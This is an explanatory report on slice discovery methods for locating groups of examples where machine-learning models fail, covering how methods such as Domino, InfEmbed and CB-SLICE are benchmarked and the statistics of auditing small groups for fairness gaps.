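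When w is 4, clusters that mix right and wrong answers add more to the total. If the messages are divided into 1 to 5 and 6 to 10, the total rises from 20 to 52. The single error among messages 1 to 5 adds 12.8, and messages 6 to 10 add 19.2 because three of them have a second number of 4 and two have 0. If the messages are divided into 1 to 7 and 8 to 10, the increase is only 13.7. It comes from the single error among messages 1 to 7, since messages 8 to 10 are all errors. The table gives the totals for three ways of dividing the messages, with the lowest for each weight in bold.

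| Clusters | w = 0 | w = 4 | w = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 and 6–10 | **20** | 52 | 148 |
| 1–7 and 8–10 | 30 | **43.7** | 84.9 |
| 2, 8, 9, 10 and all others | 62.1 | 62.1 | **62.1** |

With no weight on errors, the worse cluster has an error rate of 60% and includes two messages the classifier handled correctly. With a weight of 4, the cluster contains exactly the second-language writers' messages. With a weight of 8, it is just a list of the errors, and a developer looking for a common theme would also have to explain message 2.

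In this example, only weights between about 3.2 and 6.1 separate the second-language writers, and that range depends on the scale of the embedding and on where the errors fall. A developer who does not yet know the failing group cannot check which weight is right. Plumb and colleagues found that a method's performance often depended heavily on settings like this one, and that two settings with nearly the same average performance could differ in how well they found broad and narrow failures. Trying several weights and reading all the results is a sensible precaution.

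### Other substitutes for coherence

*Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) avoids the weight by defining coherence differently. Its method, InfEmbed, groups errors that are "wrong for the same reason", where the reason lies in the training data. The influence of a training example on a test example is how much the test example's loss would change if the developer retrained the model without that training example. Retraining for every example would take far too long, so InfEmbed estimates the influence from the model's gradients, which show how the loss responds to small changes in the parameters.

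InfEmbed groups test examples that the same training examples influence in similar ways. To avoid comparing test examples using one number for every training example, it gives each example a short influence embedding. The embeddings are built so that the dot product of any two estimates the influence of one example on the other. InfEmbed then runs k-means on the embeddings of the test examples.

The similarity measure automatically gives errors extra weight. In the simplest version, which uses only the model's last layer, the similarity between two examples is the similarity of their embeddings multiplied by an error term, the similarity of their prediction errors. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.2 for each of two complaints, their error term is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.28. If it gives the correct label for a third complaint a probability of 0.99, the error term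 between that complaint and either of the others is 0.016, so the error term for two mistakes is 80 times as large as the one for a mistake and a confident correct answer.

The user still has to choose the number of clusters, but a variant of InfEmbed takes a rule instead, such as "at least 50 examples and accuracy below 60%", and splits clusters until they satisfy the rule or become too small. InfEmbed needs the model's parameters and training data, which an outside auditor of a commercial chatbot would rarely have, whereas Domino needs only the model's outputs. Different groups of people may also experience errors with the same cause. If the training data contained few misspellings, InfEmbed could put second-language writers and hurried native speakers in one slice. That would help an engineer fix the problem but would obscure which people it affects.

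Yu and colleagues instead measure a slice's coherence by linking each example to its nearest neighbours in the embedding space, then dividing the number of links inside the slice by the number of examples in it. They call this manifold compactness, because data with many dimensions often lie near a curved surface, or manifold, where straight-line distance can be a misleading measure of closeness. On celebrity photographs, compactness always rose when the researchers narrowed a slice, for example from all men to blond men. Variance, a more common measure of spread, should have fallen each time but did not always do so.

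Their method looks for the slice of a given size that maximises total loss plus λ times the number of internal links. Suppose each of the ten messages is linked to its immediate neighbours, every link counts once in each direction, and each error has a loss of 1. With a slice size of three, messages 8, 9 and 10 have the highest score, 3 + 4λ, for any positive λ. With a slice size of four, the method chooses the four errors (4 + 4λ) if λ is below 0.5, and messages 7 to 10 (3 + 6λ) if it is above. The user therefore still has to make a good guess at the size of the failing slice. Unlike most earlier methods, this one needs only a loss for each example, so it also works on tasks other than classification, such as locating objects in street scenes.

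### Starting from a description

Clustering finds a set of examples first and then looks for a description. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, start with a description and then find examples that match it. They study models that locate objects in images, where a failure may depend on how objects relate to each other, as when a bicycle is partly hidden behind a car. They argue that clusters of embeddings and combinations of tags don't capture such relations well.

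GH-ESD prompts a language model to list conditions that should make the task hard, such as "bicycle at night" or "bicycle lying on the ground". It adds others based on automatic captions for a sample of the images, which can reveal patterns peculiar to the dataset. A model that handles both images and text then scores how well each object fits each condition, using the relative probabilities it assigns to the answers "yes" and "no".

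The last step checks whether errors become more common as objects match the condition more closely. GH-ESD sorts the objects that score above 0.5, moves a window along the ordered list and fits a straight line between score and error within each window. It keeps the condition if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2. This guards against conditions that sound plausible but are unrelated to errors, though using the steepest slope from many windows makes it more likely that a condition passes by chance.

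Every slice in GH-ESD begins as a sentence, so it is clear how to describe it. But the method can only find slices that a language model suggests or a caption mentions. It is a compromise between listing groups in advance and searching without a list. A language model can produce a much longer list than a committee can, but it could easily leave out the same unfamiliar groups.

CB-SLICE, by Konforti and colleagues, describes failing groups using concepts that the classifier itself predicts. It works on concept bottleneck models, which first predict a set of named concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry" in a photograph of a skin lesion, then choose a label from those predictions alone. The method finds the concepts that most affect the label on misclassified examples and clusters those examples by their scores on these concepts. To describe a cluster, it changes one concept at a time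 and reports the ones that do most to move examples out of the cluster.

The descriptions can show what went wrong as well as where. In one test, a model had to add two handwritten digits. CB-SLICE found a slice in which the model misread a 3 on the right as a 2 and so answered 5 instead of 6. In other slices, the model recognised every important concept, but those concepts had rarely appeared together in its training data. Among the celebrity photographs, one such slice consisted of men with blond hair and without a big nose, a combination found in about 1.5% of the male examples and 22% of the female ones. An engineer would address the first problem by making the digits easier to tell apart and the second by collecting more photographs of blond men.

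CB-SLICE clusters only the examples that the model got wrong, so its slices alone cannot show how often the model fails on the people or things they describe. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a model that is 90% accurate on pictures of zebras with people. A method that returns only the 10% that the model got wrong would make its accuracy look like zero. A developer should therefore measure accuracy on all the examples that fit a slice's description. Konforti and colleagues also acknowledge that CB-SLICE depends on complete and accurate concept labels. If the concepts don't include "second-language writer" or something close to it, CB-SLICE cannot name that group.

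### What the search needs before it starts

All of these methods depend on identifying which answers are wrong. The developers of a classifier can compare its predictions with the labels, though bad labels will produce false slices and hide real ones. For open-ended tasks, which have no such labels, a developer could use Yu and colleagues' method, which accepts any numerical loss, with scores from a judge (a language model that grades another model's answers). The judge's mistakes would then affect the search. If the judge rated answers to second-language writers too generously, those answers would not look like failures, and no clustering method would group them together.

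Clustering also works only if the data already contains enough of the failing examples. *The Spotlight* acknowledges that its method can reveal systematic errors but cannot show that a model has none. Minimum group sizes make small groups even easier to miss. Going by OpenAI's estimate, a random sample of 10,000 weekly ChatGPT users would include only about seven who show possible signs of psychosis or mania. SliceLine's usual minimum of 1% would require 100 users, and Spotlight's recommended minimum would require 200, so neither method could isolate these users even if the chatbot failed all seven. Developers can collect more examples from a rare group, but only if they have already thought of that group.

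Finally, the representation of the examples must distinguish the failing group from the rest. Most methods use embeddings for this, while GH-ESD and CB-SLICE need a model that can recognise the relevant condition or concept in the input. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that embeddings trained on web data may reflect social biases, and ask whether this makes some under-represented groups harder to find.

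An embedding can also be accurate and still organise the data by the wrong property. The ten messages were easy to cluster because their positions reflected how standard their English was, but many text embeddings mainly reflect topic. If the line ran from refunds to late deliveries, the three messages from second-language writers might sit at positions 2, 6 and 10, among messages that the classifier handled well. A heavy weight on errors could still group them together, but it would add every unrelated mistake to the group. The developer would then have to read the errors and notice the non-standard English themselves, much as the radiologist noticed the missing drains.

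## How often clustering methods find the right group

Researchers can score a slice discovery method only if they already know where a model fails. Most therefore create the failures themselves by altering the training data so that a model does badly on chosen examples, and then count how many of these failures the method finds. A few have run the methods on ordinary models and checked the results afterwards.

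### Domino's 1,235 tests

Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 tests for Domino: 984 with photographs of celebrities and everyday objects, 221 with chest X-rays and 30 with EEGs (recordings of the brain's electrical activity). Each test had a dataset, a classifier and at least one ground-truth slice (a failing slice that the researchers knew about). Some slices were rare, making up 1% to 10% of their class. In others, up to 30% of the labels were wrong. In the rest, the label tended to occur with an irrelevant feature, such as a chest drain in X-rays of collapsed lungs.

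Domino recovered 36% of the known slices, while no earlier method recovered more than 23%. Rare slices were generally the hardest to find, so small groups of users may also be hard to find.

Domino's top-ranked description was also the exact name of the slice, or a synonym, in about 35% of cases. The detailed results cover only the photographs, where the rate was 34.7% for rare slices, 39.0% for mislabelled ones and 41.0% for correlations. For many of these tests, the candidate descriptions were the 10,000 most common words on Wikipedia, which can describe a slice with a one-word name but not one such as "older people writing in a second language". Domino did describe a group of people in three EEG tests, where a seizure detector did badly on young patients and the phrases Domino selected from doctors' reports mentioned young age.

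A much simpler method, which groups examples by correct label and prediction, also did well. It puts all the missed diseases in one group and all the false alarms in another. On photographs with a planted correlation, it beat Domino's clustering. A classifier that relies on drains will mostly miss patients without drains, so the group of missed cases is close to the failing slice. Correlations made up 706 of the 1,235 tests. For failures caused by correlations, a developer might do just as well by reading the errors one type at a time.

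### What precision-at-10 measures

Eyuboglu and colleagues scored the methods by precision-at-10. They took the ten examples that best fit a discovered slice and calculated what share belonged to the known failing slice. If eight of the ten were collapsed lungs without a drain, the score would be 0.8. They did this for every slice a method returned and kept the highest score.

This is a lenient measure. A slice of 1,000 images can get a perfect score even if the other 990 have nothing to do with the failure. The method needs to find only ten failing examples, even if there are 500. The researchers also use the answers to pick the best slice, whereas a developer would have to recognise it among the others.

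A slice can have a high precision-at-10 even when most of its images fall outside the known failure. Konforti and colleagues ran Domino on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which land birds usually appear on land and water birds on water, so models tend to fail on birds in the wrong setting. With one of their models, Domino's precision-at-10 was 0.72, but on average only 17% of each matching slice belonged to the known failure. A developer would probably see the pattern in the top ten images, but retraining the model on the whole slice would mostly use images from outside the known failure.

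### SpotCheck

A classifier may have failures that nobody planted, and a method gets no credit for finding one. Plumb and colleagues avoid this problem with SpotCheck, a test in which they know every failure. It generates pictures of coloured shapes and trains a classifier to detect whether each picture contains a square. To plant a failure, such as striped orange squares next to orange text on a speckled background, it mislabels every training picture that fits the description. The resulting classifiers were almost always wrong on pictures that fit the description and about 99% accurate on the rest.

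The scoring is also stricter. A slice counts towards a failure if at least 80% of the slice's pictures belong to that failure. A method finds a failure if the slices that count towards it together contain at least 80% of the failure's pictures. The discovery rate is the share of a model's failures that the method finds. Plumb and colleagues ran 100 of these tests, with one to three failures in each, on Domino, PlaneSpot, Spotlight and Barlow, an older method that uses a decision tree.

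They then planted failures such as "zebras" or "elephants with people" in models trained on real photographs. This is harder, so they lowered both thresholds to 50%. The model learned all the intended failures in 65 of 90 attempts, and the photograph results come from those 65.

| Method | Discovery rate, synthetic pictures | Discovery rate, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.48 |
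| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.09 |

Every method did much worse on photographs, even with the looser thresholds. Domino also overtook Spotlight, partly because Domino uses CLIP embeddings, which probably suit photographs better than drawings of shapes. A method's score on one kind of data is therefore a poor guide to its score on another. The researchers had also tuned each method on 20 extra synthetic tests with known failures, which a developer looking for unknown failures could not do.

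On the synthetic pictures, only 2% to 9% of the slices were false alarms, meaning they matched no planted failure. Plumb and colleagues could not calculate this rate for photographs, because a slice that matched no planted failure might have reflected a real failure they did not know about.

### More failures and narrower failures

The methods found a smaller share of failures when a model had more of them, largely because they tended to merge separate failures into one slice. Suppose a slice combines 60 images from one failure with 40 from another. Neither failure makes up 80% of the slice, so neither counts as found. With a threshold of 50%, the larger failure could count as found, but the smaller one still would not. A person looking at the slice would have a similar problem, since no single description fits all the images.

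Plumb and colleagues point out that earlier tests, including Domino's, mostly planted one failure per model, so their results may have been too optimistic. A chatbot probably has far more than three failures.

Narrower failures were also harder to find. SpotCheck defines each failure by five to seven features. Most features have two possible values, so each extra feature roughly halves the number of matching pictures. A failure with seven features has about a quarter as many pictures as one with five, so a clustering algorithm can more easily merge it into a larger cluster. Every method except Spotlight found fewer of the narrower failures on synthetic pictures, and all four methods found fewer of them on photographs.

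The same is probably true of groups of people. For example, a clustering method would be less likely to isolate older speakers of African American Vernacular English than all speakers of the dialect.

### Can people describe what the methods find?

All of these scores compare sets of examples, but a developer has to describe the failure in words before they can do much about it. Johnson and colleagues tested this step on a model that recognises objects in photographs. They studied the model's natural errors rather than planting failures.

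The researchers ran Domino and PlaneSpot on the model's results for five kinds of object: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object they took four slices from each method and, for comparison, four random samples of the model's errors. This gave 60 sets of images. They recruited 15 computer science students with some experience of machine learning and showed each student 12 sets, without saying which method had produced them. For each set, the participants saw 20 images, with the errors marked, and wrote a description of where they thought the model did badly. They also selected the images that fitted their description and rated how hard it was to write.

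This produced 180 hypotheses, three for each set. To check one, the researchers collected up to 40 photographs that matched the description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted the hypothesis as correct if accuracy was more than 20 percentage points lower than on a sample of photographs of the same object. For 44 hypotheses they could not find 15 matching photographs, which left 136 to check. The results are therefore weak evidence about very narrow descriptions, which are the kind needed to describe a small group.

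Of these 136 hypotheses, 70 (51%) were correct. The share correct was 73% for Domino's slices, 49% for PlaneSpot's and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant, so Domino seems to help, while PlaneSpot's benefit is uncertain. Even with Domino, about one hypothesis in four would have led a developer to pursue a problem that was small or did not exist.

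PlaneSpot found more of the planted failures than Domino in photographs from the same collection, but Domino scored higher in the user study. That difference was not statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence that the ranking reverses on natural errors. It is still a reason not to choose a method by its score on planted failures alone.

Participants found the slices from both methods easier to describe than random errors. On average, their descriptions fitted about 13 of the 20 images in a slice, compared with 9 of 20 random errors. But descriptions that fitted more images were no more likely to be correct. Of those that fitted at least 15 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of the two methods' slices.

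People also described the same slice differently. All three viewers gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot. For one of these, all three wrote that the model did badly on broccoli on pizza. For 30%, they gave three different descriptions. A developer who asks only one person may therefore miss the right description. Johnson and colleagues suggest using these differences by having a team discuss several hypotheses for each slice.

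### The selection trap

A slice can be easy to describe but misleading, because the method looks for examples the model got wrong. In the zebra example, the model was right about 90% of the zebras with people, but a slice containing only its mistakes would suggest that it fails on all of them. Johnson and colleagues suspect that this explains why coherence did not predict correctness.

The same thing could happen with people. Suppose a chatbot fails in 5% of its conversations, no matter who is writing, and 1,000 of its conversations are with second-language writers. About 50 of these will fail, and the 50 may look very alike because of how they are written. A developer could easily mistake them for evidence that the chatbot serves second-language writers worse than everyone else.

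Measuring accuracy on every example that fits the description avoids this problem, but collecting those examples by hand takes a long time, so Johnson and colleagues checked only a sample for each hypothesis.

### Checking a hypothesis with SemSlicer

*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents SemSlicer, a tool that uses language models to collect examples that match a criterion. The user enters the criterion, such as "Muslim", and SemSlicer turns it into a yes-or-no question, "Is the text related to Muslim?" In the most accurate fully automatic version, GPT-4 answers the question for eight texts, and a smaller, cheaper model uses those answers as a guide to label every text in the dataset. The developer can then compare the tested model's accuracy on the "yes" texts with its overall accuracy.

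A keyword search would take less computation but would miss texts that express the idea in other words. In one set of hotel reviews, searching for "location" found 6% of the reviews about location. A longer search that included terms such as "walk" and "near" found 65%.

Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 known slices in four collections of text. They measured its accuracy with the F1 score, which is high only if the tool finds most of the right texts and few wrong ones. The automatic version averaged 71.6%, with scores from 30% for comments about men to 97% for book reviews. Some low scores may reflect poor human labels. When the researchers reread 40 apparent mistakes from four low-scoring slices, they judged that SemSlicer had been right about 24.

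Models did significantly worse than average on seven of the 26 slices. SemSlicer identified all seven, with one false alarm, even though its slices were imperfect. Labelling 6,000 comments for one slice cost about $1.70, compared with an estimated $432 for human workers.

However, nearly all of these slices concern what a text is about, such as comments that mention women, and not who wrote it. A developer could ask SemSlicer whether a message seems to come from a second-language writer, but Yang and colleagues did not test questions about who wrote a text. Such a question could not work where the message contains no sign of who wrote it.

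SemSlicer may be more useful for finding groups the model fails when the developer already has records of people's traits. Yang and colleagues gave it to a researcher who was comparing language models' judgements of social behaviour with those of people from different backgrounds. The researcher used it to pick out texts about age-related power imbalances. On these texts, the models agreed most with millennials and much less with people over 40, a pattern the researcher had not seen in the full dataset. This was one person's analysis, but it shows how a gap between groups can be visible only in a particular subset of the data.

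### Finding shortcuts in chest X-rays

Slice discovery has produced at least one plausible new explanation for a naturally occurring failure in medical imaging. *Slicing Through Bias*, which found that chest drains explained much of a gap in model accuracy between men and women, also examined models that detect atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Its method clusters X-rays with the disease separately from those without it, then compares the clusters where the model does best and worst.

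When the researchers looked at these clusters, they noticed that the X-rays differed in whether they showed the wires of a heart monitor. They labelled 100 X-rays from each of the four clusters to check:

| Patients | Wires visible, worst cluster | Wires visible, best cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Without atelectasis | 95% | 10% |
| With atelectasis | 50% | 99% |

A model that treated wires as a sign of disease would produce this result, because it would raise false alarms for healthy patients with wires and miss the disease in patients without them. The researchers suggest this may also help explain differences in accuracy between men and women for atelectasis.

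The researchers had to label only 400 X-rays to reach this hypothesis, instead of the whole collection. But they were not radiologists, and comparing the best and worst clusters does not show how accurate the model is on all X-rays with wires. The chest drains are a weaker test of the method, because earlier work had already identified them and the researchers had labels for them. The researchers also warn that looking at the clusters would not help find other problematic features if they are not visible to the human eye.

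### Newer methods and their benchmarks

Later methods score much higher, but on different tests. Konforti and colleagues tested CB-SLICE on Waterbirds, celebrity photographs, pictures of cats and dogs, and pairs of handwritten digits, all with known or planted biases. Its average precision-at-10 was between 0.78 and 1.00, compared with 0.41 to 0.86 for Domino on the same models. CB-SLICE probably benefits from clustering only errors, because correctly classified examples cannot dilute its slices. It also found failures beyond the known ones, but the researchers judged these only by inspection.

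Zhang and colleagues tested GH-ESD on natural errors. Three computer vision researchers reviewed the mistakes of several object-detection models and defined 21 failing slices, such as bicycles partly hidden by a person. GH-ESD had a precision-at-10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best competing method. But before the test, the researchers replaced every mistake outside the defined slices with the correct answer. This made the scoring cleaner and the search easier than it would be in a real dataset, which contains many unrelated errors.

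Most of GH-ESD's score came from conditions that a language model suggested from a description of the task, without seeing the images. These conditions scored 0.62 on their own, while conditions based on image captions scored 0.21. A good list of conditions can therefore find many failures that a developer has not thought of. But the experts who defined the slices may have thought of the same well-known difficulties as the language model, and the test would not have included a failure that neither expected.

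Scores from different papers are hard to compare even when the method and dataset have the same names. On Waterbirds, Zhang and colleagues give Domino a precision-at-10 of 1.00, while Konforti and colleagues give it 0.53 to 0.72, depending on the model. The scores probably differ partly because Konforti and colleagues searched data drawn from the training set, where birds in the wrong setting are rare, whereas they are common in the standard validation data. On NICO++, another set of photographs with planted correlations, Domino scored only 0.24 to 0.27.

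### What planted failures show about natural ones

Planted failures are often more extreme than natural ones. SpotCheck's classifiers were almost always wrong on the chosen pictures and almost always right on the rest, whereas the customer-service agent's success rate differed by about 11 percentage points between dialects. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that slices were particularly hard to find when the planted problem was weak, so clustering methods could well find natural failures less often than planted ones.

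Planting a failure with wrong labels may also make it easier to find. A classifier trained on wrong labels for striped orange squares has learned to treat them differently from other squares, so its embeddings may separate them clearly. A model that has seen too little of a dialect has not been taught to treat it differently in this way. Plumb and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether failures planted with wrong labels resemble natural ones.

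Some errors in the scores also make methods look worse than they are. A model trained on real photographs will have natural failures as well as planted ones, and a method that finds the natural ones instead will score too low. The low discovery rates on photographs may therefore somewhat understate how well the methods work.

Tests with planted failures are more reliable for showing what makes the search harder. Methods found a smaller share of the failures when a model had several or when the failures were narrower. This held for both synthetic pictures and photographs, and there is no obvious reason natural failures would be different. But researchers can plant a failure only if they can label it, so somebody must already have thought of it. These tests are less informative about failures that are hard to put into words or that depend on traits nobody has recorded.

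For natural failures, researchers can check whether a hypothesis is correct, but they cannot calculate a discovery rate because nobody has a complete list of the failures. The 73% for Domino in the user study is the share of hypotheses that were correct. The model could have had many other failures that none of the slices contained. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like Domino could give developers a false sense of security, and advise them to also keep testing their models on accurately labelled, representative data.

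## Telling a real group failure from chance

A group found by a search may have a high failure rate only because the chatbot happened to fail a few of its members in the test data. This is common because failure rates for small groups are noisy, and a search that examines many groups is likely to find at least one with a high rate by chance.

### How many people a test needs

Suppose a chatbot fails 10% of its users, and the test data include ten people from one group. Even if the chatbot serves this group as well as everyone else, there is a 26% chance that it will fail at least two of the ten, giving an apparent failure rate of 20% or more. If the group's true rate is 15%, there is a 54% chance that it will fail one or none of them, and the group will look no worse off than average.

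Larger gaps and larger groups are easier to detect. In one set of simulations in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a test detected a gap of 15 percentage points in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 members and in about 95% when it had 120. Some groups are too small for any result to be convincing. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, consider a model that rejects 90% of people. Even if the model rejects everyone in a group, the group needs at least 35 members for its rejection rate to differ significantly from the average.

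Ferrara and colleagues also criticise the common practice of flagging any gap above a fixed threshold, such as 10 percentage points. In a set of criminal-justice records, this rule flagged one small group in about half of 20 random splits of the same data. The rule can also miss a smaller gap in a large group, even though the evidence for it is much stronger.

NIST's *Sample sizes required*, from the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives a formula for the number of members needed to detect a difference from a known baseline:

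members = ((z₁ × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀))²

Here p₀ is the baseline failure rate and p₁ is the group's. The value of z₁ depends on the significance level, the probability of a false alarm when there is no gap. The value of z₂ depends on the power, the probability of detecting a gap that exists. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.842. With a baseline of 10% and a group rate of 15%, the formula gives ((1.96 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.357) ÷ 0.05)², or about 316 members. If the group makes up 1% of users, a random sample needs about 31,600 test cases to include that many.

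This assumes that the cases are independent, but several messages from one person are not. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) reports that ignoring such dependence between test questions understated the uncertainty in a model's average score by a factor of about 1.4 to 2.1. Even a factor of 1.4 would roughly double the number of cases needed.

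### What each extra candidate costs

A developer who tests 1,000 groups at the 5% significance level should expect about 50 false alarms if the chatbot serves all the groups equally well. If ten of the groups did have a real gap and each test had 80% power, the developer would get about eight correct alarms along with about 50 false ones, and no way to tell them apart.

Even a few comparisons can produce a significant difference by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison* simulated four equally good language models answering the same 400 questions and compared every pair. At least one of the six comparisons was significant in 19.2% of runs. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, reduced this to 4.2%.

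For 1,000 candidate groups, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance level from 0.05 to 0.00005 and raises z₁ from 1.96 to about 4.06. The table shows the effect on the search for the group that makes up 1% of users.

| Candidate groups | Members needed for 80% power | Random test cases needed | Power with only 316 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 316 | 31,600 | 80% |
| 20 | 583 | 58,300 | 48% |
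| 1,000 | 921 | 92,100 | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,499 | 149,900 | 2% |

Searching a million candidate groups requires less than five times as much data as testing one. But a developer who collects 31,600 cases and only then decides to search 1,000 groups will probably miss the failing one.

Twenty yes-or-no traits produce 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 candidate groups if each description specifies every trait, and about 3.5 billion if descriptions can leave traits out. The small size of these groups is a bigger problem than their number. A group defined by all twenty traits contains, on average, about one user in a million, so a random sample would need about 1.6 billion cases to include 1,500 of its members.

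In real datasets, groups become too small to test reliably after combining only a few traits. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) examined which patients receive different predictions from equally accurate clinical models. The data gave adequate statistical power for 75% of groups defined by one trait, 31.3% of those defined by two and none of those defined by three. The group with the largest apparent problem also had a very uncertain estimate.

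### Fairness gerrymandering

Testing one trait at a time keeps the list short but can hide a failure completely. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical population divided evenly by race and sex, and a classifier that accepts only black men and white women. The classifier accepts half of each race and half of each sex, so checking either trait alone shows no disparity, yet it rejects every black woman and every white man. The paper calls this fairness gerrymandering and points out that it can happen by accident.

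Their remedy is to check every group in a large set, such as all combinations of protected traits. They multiply each group's gap by its share of the population, because nobody can estimate gaps reliably for tiny groups. A gap of 5 percentage points for 1% of users scores 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, the same as a gap of 0.1 points for half of all users. Ferrara and colleagues quote other researchers' objection that this may leave small groups unprotected even when a model treats them very unfairly.

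Checking so many groups also takes a lot of computation. Kearns and colleagues prove that the task is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, or finding a rule that predicts labels somewhat better than guessing even if no available rule is perfect. In an audit, the labels are the classifier's own decisions and the rules are descriptions of groups. Suppose a lender's model approves half of all applicants but only 20% of a group that makes up a tenth of them. Predicting rejection for that group and approval for everyone else would be right 56% of the time, so a program that is good at finding predictive rules could find the group.

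Agnostic learning is hard in the worst case, even when the rules are simple combinations of yes-or-no traits, so under standard assumptions about computation, no program can audit every dataset efficiently. But common learning methods often succeed on real data. For example, Kearns and colleagues used simple regression to audit models trained on a crime dataset with 18 protected attributes.

Their theory assumes that the auditor knows everyone's protected traits and that the family of groups is not too flexible. The family must have a bounded VC dimension, which is the largest number of people that its groups can divide up in every possible way. Without this limit, an auditor could accuse any imperfect classifier of being unfair to the exact set of people it got wrong. That accusation would fit the test data perfectly but would provide no evidence about future users.

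### Multicalibration

In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) try to protect a large family of groups during training. They study models that predict probabilities, such as the chance that someone will repay a mortgage. A model is calibrated for a group if, for example, about 70% of the members it gives a 70% chance do repay. It is multicalibrated if it is approximately calibrated for every group in a chosen family, including overlapping groups.

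Calibration for a few large groups is a weak guarantee. A model could give everyone in a poor community the community's average chance of repaying a loan. It would be calibrated for the community as a whole but would underrate its good borrowers. Multicalibration rules this out if the family includes a group made up of those borrowers. The training algorithm looks for a group with miscalibrated predictions, corrects them and repeats until it finds no more. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that this barely reduces overall accuracy.

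The guarantee requires each group to make up at least a minimum share of the population. The bound on the data needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, while the running time grows in proportion to the number itself. Going from 1,000 groups to a million therefore doubles the data bound but multiplies the running time by 1,000. Lowering the minimum share from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the data bound by about 32.

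A computer must also be able to identify each group's members efficiently from the available data. This excludes the at-risk users in Kempermann and colleagues' experiment, whose questions had the same wording as everyone else's, unless the developer knows something else about them. A chatbot's free-text answers also contain no probability to calibrate, so a developer would have to apply the method to something else, such as a model that predicts when the chatbot will fail.

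### Guarantees for an audit

*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) offers statistical guarantees for auditing a finished model. Its methods need only the model's outputs on test data and work with almost any performance measure.

One method certifies groups by calculating a limit on how badly the model does for each. All the limits hold at once with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The auditor calculates them with the bootstrap, drawing many new samples from the test data with replacement. The largest deviation across all the groups in each sample shows how far chance alone can push an estimate. This accounts for overlap between groups, so it gives tighter limits than a Bonferroni correction.

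The other method flags groups whose gap exceeds a tolerance. Cherian and Candès consider a false flag less harmful than a false certificate, so here they control only the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong. They use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the groups by p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large. With 1,000 candidates and a 10% limit on false discoveries, it flags ten groups if each has a p-value of at most 10% × 10 ÷ 1,000 = 0.001. A Bonferroni correction at the 5% level would require each p-value to be at most 0.00005.

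Cherian and Candès tested this using records of 6,781 people on COMPAS, a tool US courts have used to predict reoffending. They looked for combinations of race, sex and age for which the tool wrongly labelled people high-risk at least 5 percentage points more often than average. Earlier work had found a gap between black and white defendants. They flagged nearly every group of people under 25, and among black defendants they traced the problem to the younger ones.

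Certification can cover an infinite family of groups if the family has a finite VC dimension, but flagging needs a finite list. The proof also assumes that no group's share of the population is close to zero, and that the groups either do not overlap or have a yes-or-no outcome. Small groups remain difficult in practice. The first version of the certification method gave limits that were too loose to be useful for all but the largest groups, and the improved version still uses a cruder estimate for groups below a chosen size, such as 1% of the data.

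An auditor without a finite list of groups to check can use part of the data to find candidate groups and the rest to test them. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) argue in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* that early screening should use a more sensitive test than a formal finding of unfairness requires, because missing a real gap at that stage may be worse than raising an extra warning.

### JANUS: testing error patterns against decoys

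Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, applied a two-stage check to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Their procedure, JANUS, starts with a list of yes-or-no properties of the test questions, such as whether a question is long. The auditor must choose the list without looking at the errors that will be used to test it. Each property defines a slice, which is a type of question rather than a group of people, but the statistics are the same.

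JANUS splits the questions into a discovery set and a holdout set. In the discovery set, for each property, it calculates the difference in error rate between the questions that have it and those that don't. It then creates decoys by randomly shuffling a property's yes and no labels among the questions. A decoy has the same number of "yes" questions as the real property but no connection with the errors, so any difference in error rate it shows is due to chance.

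JANUS uses the decoys to decide how large a difference must be to select a property. Suppose 6 of 10 real properties and 8 of 200 decoys exceed some threshold. Since 4% of the decoys passed, about 0.4 of the 10 real properties should pass by chance, which is about 7% of the 6 that did. JANUS uses the lowest threshold that keeps this estimated share at or below 10%. It then checks the selected properties on the holdout set and confirms those whose difference is in the same direction and is at least 10 percentage points.

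In a controlled audit, the model had to find codes in linked tables of staff, projects and suppliers, and it answered 102 of 160 questions correctly. JANUS confirmed six patterns, five of which involved questions that required a long chain of lookups. The error rate was 65% on those questions and 7.5% on the rest, so the five patterns probably reflect one weakness. In the sixth pattern, the error rate was lower when the relevant rows were near the ends of the tables (22.5% against 50%). The audit included the long chains to make the task harder, so it shows that JANUS can detect a large, known effect.

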